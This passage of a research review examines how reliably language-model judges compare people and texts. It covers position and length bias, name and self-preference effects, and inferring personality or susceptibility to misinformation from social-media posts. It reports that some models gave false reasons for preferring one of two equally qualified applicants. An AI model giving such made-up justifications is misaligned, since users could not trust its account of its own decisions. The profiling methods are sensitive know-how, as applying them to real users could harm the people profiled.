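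GPT-4o-mini's result may reflect a preference for its own writing rather than position bias, since it wrote every answer A, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The study also randomised the order between trials, so a steady majority for A would suggest a preference for the text rather than the slot. *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, found that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second slot, choosing it in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on only 27. The corresponding counts for the second and first slots were 794 and 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

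The layout of the prompt also matters. In tests by Zarei and colleagues, all four judges favoured the second summary when the article came after the two summaries, although one was close to balanced. When the article came first, three favoured the first summary and GPT-4o-mini still favoured the second. So in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A prompt about two Twitter users has instructions but no article, and nobody appears to have tested whether the user closest to the instructions has an advantage.

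### Why close pairs flip more

Position has the most influence when a judge has little else to go on. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows why. If θ is the logarithm of a person's strength and σ is the sigmoid function, the probability that the judge picks Ann over Ben is:

σ(θ_Ann − θ_Ben + b) if Ann comes first

σ(θ_Ann − θ_Ben − b) if Ann comes second

Suppose b, the judge's preference for the first slot, is 1.3. If Ann and Ben are equally susceptible, the judge picks Ann 79% of the time when she comes first and 21% when she comes second. If Ann's θ is 4 higher than Ben's, the figures are 99.5% and 94%, so the same bias rarely changes the verdict.

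Brocai and Becker found this pattern in six models. They used texts that teachers had compared for how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. They argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking because they only confuse neighbours. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of pairs, but its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano flipped on only 22% of pairs, and its correlation was 0.69.

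That reassurance doesn't apply to the 107 user pairs. Nearly every user appears in only one pair, so errors can't average out over a ranking, and an error on a close pair counts as much as an error on a clear one.

The choice between two texts can be close even when the texts are not alike. Zarei and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the summaries in each pair were, and found an average similarity of 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that didn't, a negligible difference. For Twitter users, closeness presumably depends on how much the tweets reveal about susceptibility. Ann's dog video and Ben's complaint about flour have nothing in common, but neither helps a judge choose.

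If position decides the verdict mainly in the closest pairs, removing the bias would help less than the dilution formula suggests, because a judge that went by content would often get those pairs wrong too.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and accept a verdict only if both answers name the same person. This doubles the number of prompts and leaves the flipped pairs undecided. In the illustration above, 48 of 107 pairs would have no verdict, and the judge would be right on about 43 of the other 59. Tossing a coin for the 48 would add about 24 correct answers, for a total of about 67, the same as without swapping. Swapping therefore doesn't raise agreement if every pair needs an answer, but it does show which verdicts are more reliable, since those that are the same in both orders are right 73% of the time.

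Repeating a prompt and taking the majority answer helps when a model answers inconsistently. In Yagubyan's study, 13.6% of answers differed from the same model's majority verdict on the same pair. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of differing answers to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. But repeating a prompt in the same order can't remove position bias, because the bias favours the same slot every time.

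Another remedy is to allow ties. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judges assess each criterion separately before choosing. Together, these changes cut the share of inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. However, some pairs then end without a winner, which is a problem in the susceptibility study because every gold label names one of the two users. Scoring each tie as half correct would be fair but would give the judge no more credit than guessing.

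Researchers can also estimate the order effect, b, and subtract it. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates b for each judge together with the Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose a model picks Ann over Ben with probability 90% when she comes first and 40% when she comes second. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, is Ann's lead over Ben, and half their difference, 1.30, is b. Without the order effect, the model would pick Ann with probability σ(0.90), or 71%.

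Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 65% instead. Both methods favour Ann, so the choice between them doesn't matter for a single pair, but it does when building scores from many pairs. Averaging pulls probabilities towards 50% by varying amounts, so they generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores.

DIAL can separate the order effect from the scores without seeing every pair in both orders. In principle, three comparisons that link Ann, Ben and Cara in a triangle are enough. The 107 pairs probably contain no such triangles, so a rerun would have to include some swapped pairs. The original answers could still reveal a strong bias. If Liu and colleagues assigned the labels at random, A and B should each be correct about half the time, and a model that answered "A" on 80 of the 107 pairs would clearly be favouring the first slot.

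A judge without position bias can still disagree with people, so Cai and colleagues add a second step that uses a small number of human comparisons. This step looks for a few patterns in how the models rank the items, and uses the human answers only to decide how to combine those patterns. This needs far fewer human labels than estimating a separate score for every item. It works badly if human preferences don't fit the patterns, so the method adjusts how much weight it gives the models. Cai and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with more than 410,000 judgements from 21 models.

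Rating people one at a time doesn't fully avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* by Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shows that a model's ratings also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. When they rotated five scores evenly through all positions, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed for 31.4% of news summary ratings and the first for 11.5%. An unbiased model would choose each position 20% of the time. Averaging over ten orders improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mostly for strongly biased models. Among the models that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement.

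### Circular verdicts and juries

If a judge picks Ann over Ben, Ben over Cara and Cara over Ann, no ranking fits all three verdicts. Coin tosses would produce such a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. A judge whose position bias makes it always pick the first user would also produce one if the prompts listed Ann before Ben, Ben before Cara and Cara before Ann. If the last prompt listed Ann before Cara instead, the same judge would produce a consistent ranking without using the tweets. The absence of circles is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate.

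Circular verdicts (A over B, B over C, C over A) are rare when each verdict stays the same after the order is swapped. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of the groups of three summaries where all three verdicts held in both orders, though in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 groups met that condition. Brocai and Becker found practically no full circles, but in 4% to 29% of groups a judge's verdicts on A against B and on B against C changed with the order, while it consistently preferred A to C. That isn't necessarily an error, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

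Circles become more useful when there are several judges, which together form a jury. A simple jury averages the judges' probabilities, so an erratic judge counts as much as a steady one. The BT-σ method in *Who can we trust?* gives each judge k a noise level t_k:

probability that judge k picks i over j = σ((θ_i − θ_j) / t_k)

If Ann's score θ is 1 higher than Ben's, a judge with a noise level of 0.5 should pick her with 88% probability, and a judge with a noise level of 2 should pick her with 62% probability. A program searches for the scores and noise levels that best fit all the judges' probabilities, without using human labels. Judges that contradict themselves get high noise levels and have less influence on the scores.

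When eight small open models judged news summaries, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 for plain averaging, 0.494 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.505 for BT-σ. Most of the improvement over averaging came from using a Bradley-Terry model at all, and BT-σ's weighting of the judges added a little more. Judges with lower noise levels produced far fewer circular preferences (a correlation of 0.90) and tended to agree better with humans (0.72).

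BT-σ needs token probabilities, which restricts it mostly to open models. A similar method by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, works with plain verdicts. In their simulations, the unweighted model, which treats unequal judges as equal, produced biased scores. As the number of comparisons grew, its confidence intervals shrank around those scores and contained the true values less and less often.

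Neither method can detect an error that most of the judges share. If every model in a jury chose the user with more words, their verdicts would be perfectly consistent and wrong in the same way.

### Longer texts

When Zarei and colleagues used first drafts of the summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the pairs on which the judges reached a decision, and winning summaries were on average 13 to 14 words longer. After they made the models rewrite each summary until its length was within 10% of a target, the longer summary won about 57% of pairs, with an average difference of about one word.

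This shows that a comparison of texts of unequal length is partly a comparison of their lengths. The judges may not have rewarded length for its own sake, since a longer summary can contain more useful information. Liu and colleagues gave each user the same number of tweets but don't mention controlling the number of words, and five tweets by one user can be much longer than five by another.

### Picking the better of two job applicants

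Most of these studies compare texts, whereas the susceptibility task compares people. The closest well-studied equivalent is résumé screening. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified. They started from 186 real job descriptions and had a language model write a résumé that met all the requirements of a job. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. They asked nine models to pick the better applicant, with the option to abstain, and randomized the order of the résumés.

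The table gives results for five of the models. The ranges show the difference between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | Correct with one differing qualification | Correct with three | Abstained when applicants were equal (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
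| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Good models can therefore compare people reliably when they are given the relevant facts. Most errors were abstentions, so a score near 50% doesn't mean the model was guessing. On software jobs, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better applicant in 72% of pairs, abstained in 26% and picked the worse one in about 2%. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar score, 74%, but picked the worse applicant in about 14%. A forced choice like the one in the susceptibility study hides this difference because the model can't abstain.

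When two applicants were equally qualified, some models produced false reasons for preferring one, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. The share of correct choices was also nine percentage points lower on average with real, anonymised résumés from Reddit than with artificial ones.

Tweets are likely to be harder still, since many user pairs may show no clear sign of susceptibility. In those cases, the judge should often abstain.

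### Names

Some models judge applicants differently depending on their names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. They gave 14 models one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White-sounding names, and it favoured men by 1.92 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

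A two-point gap looks small because GPT-3.5-turbo treated both applicants alike in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it favoured the White-sounding name 68% of the time. Such a weak preference might have more influence in a forced comparison, where the judge can't give two similar people the same answer.

When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models selected White men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. *FAIRE* (2025), another résumé benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated Asian and Black applicants lower. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap for the same Llama model, so the direction of a bias depends on the test as well as the model.

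Telling a model to ignore a name may not stop the name from affecting its judgment. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts with redacted names.

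### A preference for machine-written text

Models may also favour text like their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chat models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between the human summary and its own, without seeing the other sections. The two summaries appeared in random order, and the instructions limited the length of the new ones.

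After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two shares, so 82% for GPT-4o means it would pick its own version about 91% of the time and the human version 9%. In a simulated selection process, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

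"Self-preference" may not be the best name for this effect, because much of it could be a general preference for polished, machine-written text. The effect was much weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the alternative came from another model. GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b when it judged summaries by several models, including itself.

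Xu, Li and Jiang tested two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced the bias to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut GPT-4o's bias to 41%, so much of the improvement from voting could come from added noise, and the lower bias doesn't necessarily mean the verdicts are more accurate.

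### What could carry over to tweets

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of these effects on the choice between two Twitter users. Length is the most likely to matter, because the task doesn't keep the two sets of tweets equally long. It could bias the judge in either direction, since a longer set has more room for both suspicious remarks and signs of careful thought.

Names should matter less, because the prompt calls people "User A" and "User B". They can still appear in the tweets, since people mention relatives and retweets usually show the name of the original account. The tweets probably date from the first years of the pandemic, before ChatGPT, so a preference for machine-written text is unlikely to have affected the original pairs. It could affect a test with recent posts, because a user who has an AI tidy up their posts might look more careful, and so less susceptible,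 than someone with the same beliefs who doesn't.

The effect of dialect is less certain, because none of these résumé studies varied it. Applicants mostly write résumés in standard language, but many people tweet in dialect or slang. A model might treat non-standard spelling as a sign of poor education and infer that the user is more susceptible. The annotators might do the same, in which case correcting this bias in the model could lower its agreement with them.

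To find out, researchers could adapt the method of the résumé studies. They could write two versions of Ann's tweets that make the same claims, one in standard English and one in dialect, and have the model compare each version with Ben's tweets in both orders. Repeating the prompts would show how often the verdict changes by chance. If Ann looked more susceptible in dialect across a few hundred pairs, the difference would be due to her language, not her beliefs. Changing the dialect without changing the tone would be hard, so people who speak the dialect should check the rewritten tweets.

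## Chat models against embeddings in judging personality

Personality offers a stronger test than susceptibility because researchers can compare a model's judgments with people's own answers to an established questionnaire. People know far more about themselves than an annotator can learn from five tweets, though they may misjudge or flatter themselves. Most studies use five broad traits known as the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (anxiety and mood swings).

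### What a correlation means for two people

The personality studies had models score one person at a time. Most of them report Pearson's correlation, r, between the inferred scores and the self-reported ones. To see how well such scores would put two people in order, suppose that both kinds of score follow a joint normal distribution. For two people picked at random, the gap between their inferred scores and the gap between their self-reported scores then also have a correlation of r. The inferred order is right when both gaps have the same sign, and the probability of that is:

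probability of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A method with a correlation of 0.3 orders only ten more pairs in every hundred correctly than tossing a coin would. People who differ a lot are easier to order. If Ann's self-reported extraversion is two standard deviations above Ben's, the same method would order them correctly about 67% of the time.

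By the same formula, the chat model's 62.62% agreement on user pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, and the trained susceptibility model's 72.90% to about 0.66. But both figures measure agreement with people who had read the users' tweets. Matching questionnaire answers is harder because they depend on much that a person never posts.

### Facebook posts and the early GPT models

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, studied 1,000 adult Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each user from 1 to 5 on each personality trait, based on the user's 200 most recent status updates, which averaged 17 words each. Each zero-shot prompt contained 20 updates, and Peters and Matz averaged the ratings over all batches and three runs.

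The correlations with self-reports averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. The overall average of 0.29 would put about 59% of pairs in the right order. Peters and Matz describe this in their abstract as similar to the accuracy of models trained to infer personality. The trained model they cite for comparison did slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.37, equivalent to 62% of pairs.

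For 68 of the users, Facebook friends had also filled in a personality questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' self-reports. The sample is too small for a precise comparison, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.3 is respectable for judgments based only on someone's posts.

A bias that affects pairwise choices may not show up in an average correlation. Women in the sample rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistics. Both GPT models put the difference at almost 0.9 standard deviations. Given a random woman and a random man, the models would therefore rate the woman as more agreeable about 73% of the time, compared with about 54% for the users' own answers. The correlations were about as high within each gender as in the whole sample, so the models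 could still order two women or two men about as well as any two users.

### Interviews with 518 people

Chat models did worse on interviews. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model of the same size as Llama on transcripts from 518 US adults who had talked about the previous day, difficult experiences and how they coped. The participants had also completed a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings of conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.25 with the questionnaire scores. No other trait exceeded 0.15 with any of the three models. Telling the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate.

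Zhu and colleagues also tested shortened transcripts. With 1,000 tokens, the best correlation was 0.22, about the same as with full transcripts. With 100 tokens, most correlations fell below 0.06. Five short tweets contain roughly 100 tokens, so they may give a chat model very little evidence, at least about these traits.

Embeddings at first seemed no better. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, used embeddings of the same interviews to predict the questionnaire scores, and every correlation was below 0.12. A journal paper of October 2026 reversed this finding. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested four encoders with the same general method, ridge regression, which predicts a score from the numbers x₁, x₂ and so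 on in a person's embedding:

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training chooses the constant b and the weights w that minimize the sum of the squared errors and a penalty for large weights. The penalty matters because the largest encoder produces 3,072 numbers per person, while only about 414 people were available for training. Without it, many different sets of weights would fit those people perfectly, and most would predict badly for anyone else.

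The table gives the correlations for GPT-5 mini with a zero-shot prompt, for regressions on a small and a large encoder, and for GPT-4.1 mini after fine-tuning on the questionnaire scores. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Regression, all-mpnet-base-v2 | Regression, text-embedding-3-large | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
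| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

For conscientiousness, the zero-shot prompt would order about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the regression on the large encoder and 75% for the better fine-tuned model. The small encoder, a close relative of the one in the susceptibility study, did no better than the prompt on conscientiousness but clearly outperformed it on extraversion and agreeableness.

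These results call for some caution because the two papers report very different correlations for the same encoder, text-embedding-3-small. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.07 in the earlier paper and 0.48 in the later one, though both used the same interviews and described nearly the same method. Each test used about 104 people, and picking a different 104 at random is unlikely to change a correlation that much. The later paper does not explain the difference.

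The participants also came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The interviewers asked firefighters about fighting fires, so a trained model could easily learn to recognise the group. That would be enough for a high correlation if the groups differed in their average scores. For example, in a sample of two equally large groups whose averages were two within-group standard deviations apart, assigning everyone their group's average would produce a correlation of 0.71, but would not help rank one firefighter against another.

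This could also explain why training made such a difference, since a zero-shot model can recognise a firefighter but has no information about how the firefighters in this sample scored. With text-embedding-3-small, training on only 82 people gave a correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness, higher than training on all 414. This fits the same explanation, since a simple cue such as group membership takes few examples to learn. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the result partly to not adjusting the penalty to the amount of data. Correlations within each of the five groups would settle the question, but the main results pool all the groups.

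The weak results for openness may have more to do with the questionnaire than with the models. Its two openness items agreed poorly, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency between items) of 0.43. If that figure is a fair estimate of reliability, even participants' true openness would have a correlation of only about √0.43, or 0.66, with their questionnaire scores. For conscientiousness, where alpha was 0.69, the limit would be about 0.83.

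### Reddit posts and older benchmarks

Trained embeddings also beat a chat model on Reddit posts. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, used about 935,000 posts from a dataset of 1,568 users with known Big Five scores from 0 to 100. They trained a small neural network on OpenAI embeddings of the posts and compared it with zero-shot GPT-4o. The mean squared error was 527 for the network and 766 for GPT-4o, a reduction of 31%. The abstract reports a 45% improvement, which is the difference divided by the network's error rather than GPT-4o's. The typical errors were about 23 and 28 points on the 100-point scale.

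Squared error poorly measures how well a method ranks people. A judge who rated everyone 25 points too high would have a large error but still rank every pair correctly. GPT-4o answered on a scale from 1 to 5 and had no examples of how Reddit users score, so some of its extra error probably came from using the scale differently.

The network may also have had an unfair advantage. The dataset has about 600 posts per user, and Maharjan and colleagues treated each post as a separate case when splitting the data into training and test sets. They don't mention keeping all of a user's posts in the same set. If the same users appeared in both, the network could learn that someone who writes about a particular game in a particular style has a neuroticism score of 80, then predict that score for the same person's posts in the test set.

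Another of their results makes this more likely. When the network classified posts as written by high or low scorers, it ranked a random high scorer's post above a random low scorer's 82% to 83% of the time for all five traits. A single post of about 90 words is unlikely to reveal every trait that well, given that GPT-4 correctly ordered only about 60% of pairs using 200 Facebook updates. Pairs from opposite halves of a scale are easier to order than random pairs, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

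Chat models also failed to improve on older text classifiers. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models decide whether each trait was present or absent in 2,467 student essays, the combined posts of about 250 Facebook users, and 14,221 Reddit texts. They scored each label with F1, which combines the share of a model's uses of the label that are right with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and dataset reached an F1 of 0.5 for both "present" and "absent", though coin tosses would score about 0.5 on evenly divided data.

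No model beat the best systems from before chat models, which scored around 0.6 on the essays and Facebook posts. Mistral 7B had the most balanced result, about 0.6 for both answers, on agreeableness in the Facebook data. That result could be partly luck, given so many combinations and so few Facebook users.

Longer prompts with descriptions of each trait made the open models answer "present" more often. This hurts a yes-or-no test, but much of the effect would cancel out in a comparison of two people if both scores rose equally. Di Cursi and colleagues also told the open models to evaluate the content of the text, not the person, because many models refuse to assess people. That instruction may have made the models worse at inferring the author's personality.

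### Labels matter more than embeddings

These studies are evidence for training on labelled people, not for embeddings in general. A regression trained on questionnaire scores learns which directions in an embedding go with a trait and ignores the rest. Untrained similarity measures lack this information, including the cosine baseline, which tends to confuse topic and stance. None of the personality studies tested an untrained method, so they give no reason to expect the cosine baseline to beat a chat model.

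The interview results also show that chat models can learn from labeled data. After fine-tuning on the same kind of data as the regressions, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness. With about 104 test participants, its lead over the large encoder could be due to chance, but it was clearly no worse. Fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open model, using a less compute-intensive technique that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Its best correlation was 0.33, for agreeableness, and it learned nothing useful about conscientiousness.

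A regression on a large encoder is therefore a sensible first choice for a researcher who has labels for several hundred people and the same kind of text from each. It takes little compute and did better than prompting on every trait in the interviews, though only slightly on openness. Without labels, prompting a chat model is easier, but its correlations range from about 0.3 on long Facebook histories to almost zero on interviews.

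The trained susceptibility model also outperformed the chat model on user pairs. But the personality regressions trained on the same questionnaire scores they later had to predict, while the susceptibility model trained on reposts and then had to match annotators' opinions. Its advantage should therefore be smaller than that of a model trained on annotators' choices.

A chat model may also do better if it can ask for the information it needs, which it can't do when judging old tweets. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Peters, Cerf and Matz in which 600 people talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. When the chatbot's task was to assess their personality, its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.44 with self-reports, equivalent to ordering about 65% of pairs correctly. The correlations were lowest when it acted as a general assistant.

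### What remains when the topic is hidden

Some traits affect what people write about, and others may show more in how they write. Harbison and Goel (2026) tested this in *LEX-EC* by replacing about 30% to 40% of the words, depending on the type of text, with underscores. They kept function words (such as "I", "but" and "not"), words for emotions and ways of thinking, punctuation and emojis. "I was so nervous before the marathon in Boston" would become something like "I was so nervous before the _ in _". The models then judged, zero-shot, whether the author was high or low on each trait.

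The largest test used GPT-5.4-mini and 2,468 student essays, which averaged 672 words.

| Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.08 |

All five correlations were statistically significant with and without masking, but none was large. Even for conscientiousness, GPT-5.4-mini put only about 61% of authors in the correct half before masking and about 56% after it. The correlations for openness and agreeableness barely fell after masking, so the remaining words were enough to produce the same weak result. However, the model may have used different clues when it could see the whole text.

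Personality was harder to judge from shorter texts. In 226 students' introductions to an online course, which averaged 89 words, only extraversion showed a consistent signal, which was significant in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt but in only two after masking. Relying on topic is reasonable here, since students who mention parties or team sports may well be more extraverted, but it fails for a quiet person who likes football. With single Facebook posts of about 17 words, four of 50 correlations were significant, hardly more than the two or three expected by chance.

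The explanations did not help distinguish correct judgements from incorrect ones. When GPT-4o-mini called a student highly extraverted and cited sport or fitness, it was right 14 times and wrong 14 times. Telling it to focus on language raised the share of explanations based on style or emotion from 50% to 68%, but neither prompt was consistently more accurate across the models.

In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) deleted common function words, the kind that Harbison and Goel kept, from 102 interview transcripts before giving them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.20. Deleting the words may have contributed to these poor results, although the later interview studies, which don't mention this step, found only slightly higher correlations with zero-shot prompts.

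Style may also become less informative as more people use AI to edit their writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish human-written texts. The variation in writing complexity between texts fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed mostly the same. A judge of polished posts would therefore see less of people's natural style, though still what they write about.

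Harbison and Goel compared models ranging from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini. None did consistently better than the others. In the interviews, GPT-5 mini was no more accurate than the older GPT-4.1 Mini. These results suggest that the text is often the limiting factor, but the newer models in both comparisons are small and inexpensive. The strongest models of late 2026 may detect clues that these miss, particularly in long texts.

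### Models that agree without being right

Chat models can be very consistent when they judge people. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 34 models each rate 12 fictional students three times on how likeable and easy to get along with they seemed. The researchers had designed four profiles to be attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. The average reliability across the repeated ratings was 0.965, where 1 means identical scores. The models also ranked the profiles in almost the same order as one another, with a Kendall's W of 0.948.

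In a second test with six shorter profiles, the average ratings from 14 models correlated at 0.98 with those from 198 people. The models gave the attractive profiles higher scores than people did, and the unattractive profiles lower ones. Swapping male and female names and pronouns did not significantly change either group's ratings.

This is good evidence that chat models can reproduce a typical first impression when a profile describes someone's character clearly. But there is no correct answer to how likeable a fictional student is, so even perfect agreement could not show that the models were right. The people also agreed with each other much less than their averages suggest. One person's ratings had a reliability of only about 0.55, compared with 0.99 for the average of roughly 100 people, so a model that matches the average may still disagree with many individuals.

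Chat models' personality ratings can be consistent but inaccurate when compared with an outside standard. Peters and Matz found that repeated ratings by the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.96 with each other, but only at about 0.3 with users' own scores. In the 2025 study of 518 interviews, one GPT model's conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00 over three runs, but no model's scores for that trait correlated with participants' answers at more than 0.25.

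## Whether agreement with annotators means the judge is right

The personality studies could detect judges that were consistent but wrong, because the participants had answered a questionnaire about themselves. Liu and colleagues asked none of the Twitter users what they believed, so they could compare the three methods only with the annotators' opinions.

Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, which means that different judges, or one judge on different occasions, give the same answer. It does not establish validity, which requires that the user they pick really is more susceptible. Suppose Ann swears a lot and Ben writes formally. If three annotators and a chat model all assume that people who swear are easy to fool, they will all pick Ann, even if Ben is more susceptible.

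Agreement with annotators puts only loose limits on a judge's accuracy. Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge matches the gold label, and v the share on which the gold label names the user who really is more susceptible. Because there are only two possible answers, the judge is right when it matches a correct label or contradicts a wrong one. Its accuracy therefore lies between |a + v − 1| and 1 − |a − v|. We don't know v, but if it were 70%, the chat model, which matched 62.62% of the labels, could be right on 33% to 93% of pairs.

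A narrower estimate assumes that the judge matches correct and incorrect labels equally often:

accuracy = av + (1 − a)(1 − v)

If v is 70%, the chat model's accuracy would be 55% and the trained susceptibility model's would be 59%. The trained model's ten-point lead in agreement would shrink to four points in accuracy.

### How well people judge gullibility

Nobody appears to have measured how often people can correctly pick the more susceptible of two users from their posts. Research on related judgements suggests that this is difficult.

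Outsiders judge visible traits, such as being talkative, more accurately than internal ones, which *An English list of trait words* calls the trait-visibility effect. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* measured how well first impressions captured what was distinctive about a person, and found a coefficient of 0.16 for easily observed traits and 0.08 for hard-to-observe ones. Ratings of the hard-to-observe traits also stayed closer to what people are like in general. Susceptibility is largely internal, so annotators with five tweets may also fall back on general ideas about people.

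Even close acquaintances have trouble judging similar traits. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compared people's self-ratings with ratings by friends, relatives and others who had known them for 14 years on average. The correlation was 0.34 for open-mindedness and 0.29 for corrigibility (roughly, the willingness to accept correction). By the formula used for personality, correlations of this size correspond to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly. Self-ratings have their own errors, but strangers reading five tweets would probably not do much better.

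People also tend to overestimate how gullible others are. *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2024) found that survey participants in Britain and the United States considered other people, especially distant ones, more vulnerable to misinformation than themselves. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that Americans overestimate how many people believe false statements, but not how many believe true ones. Such a bias matters little in a pairwise comparison if it affects both users equally, but a bias about which kinds of people are gullible doesn't cancel out.

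### Stereotypes as a source of agreement

People can agree on who looks gullible in a photograph. In *Who Can Be Fooled?*, Jaeger and Meral (2020) had Dutch students rate faces for gullibility. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if individual raters' scores have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It was between 0.06 and 0.10 for three sets of neutral faces and between 0.17 and 0.33 for five sets that mixed neutral and smiling faces.

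The students rated the same people as more gullible in smiling photographs than in neutral ones. Since a smile doesn't change how gullible someone is, it probably increased agreement without improving accuracy. The second group of photographs also covered a wider age range, so smiles may not explain the whole increase. Jaeger and Meral did not measure how gullible the people in the photographs actually were, and they point out that raters could agree even if their impressions were unrelated to actual gullibility.

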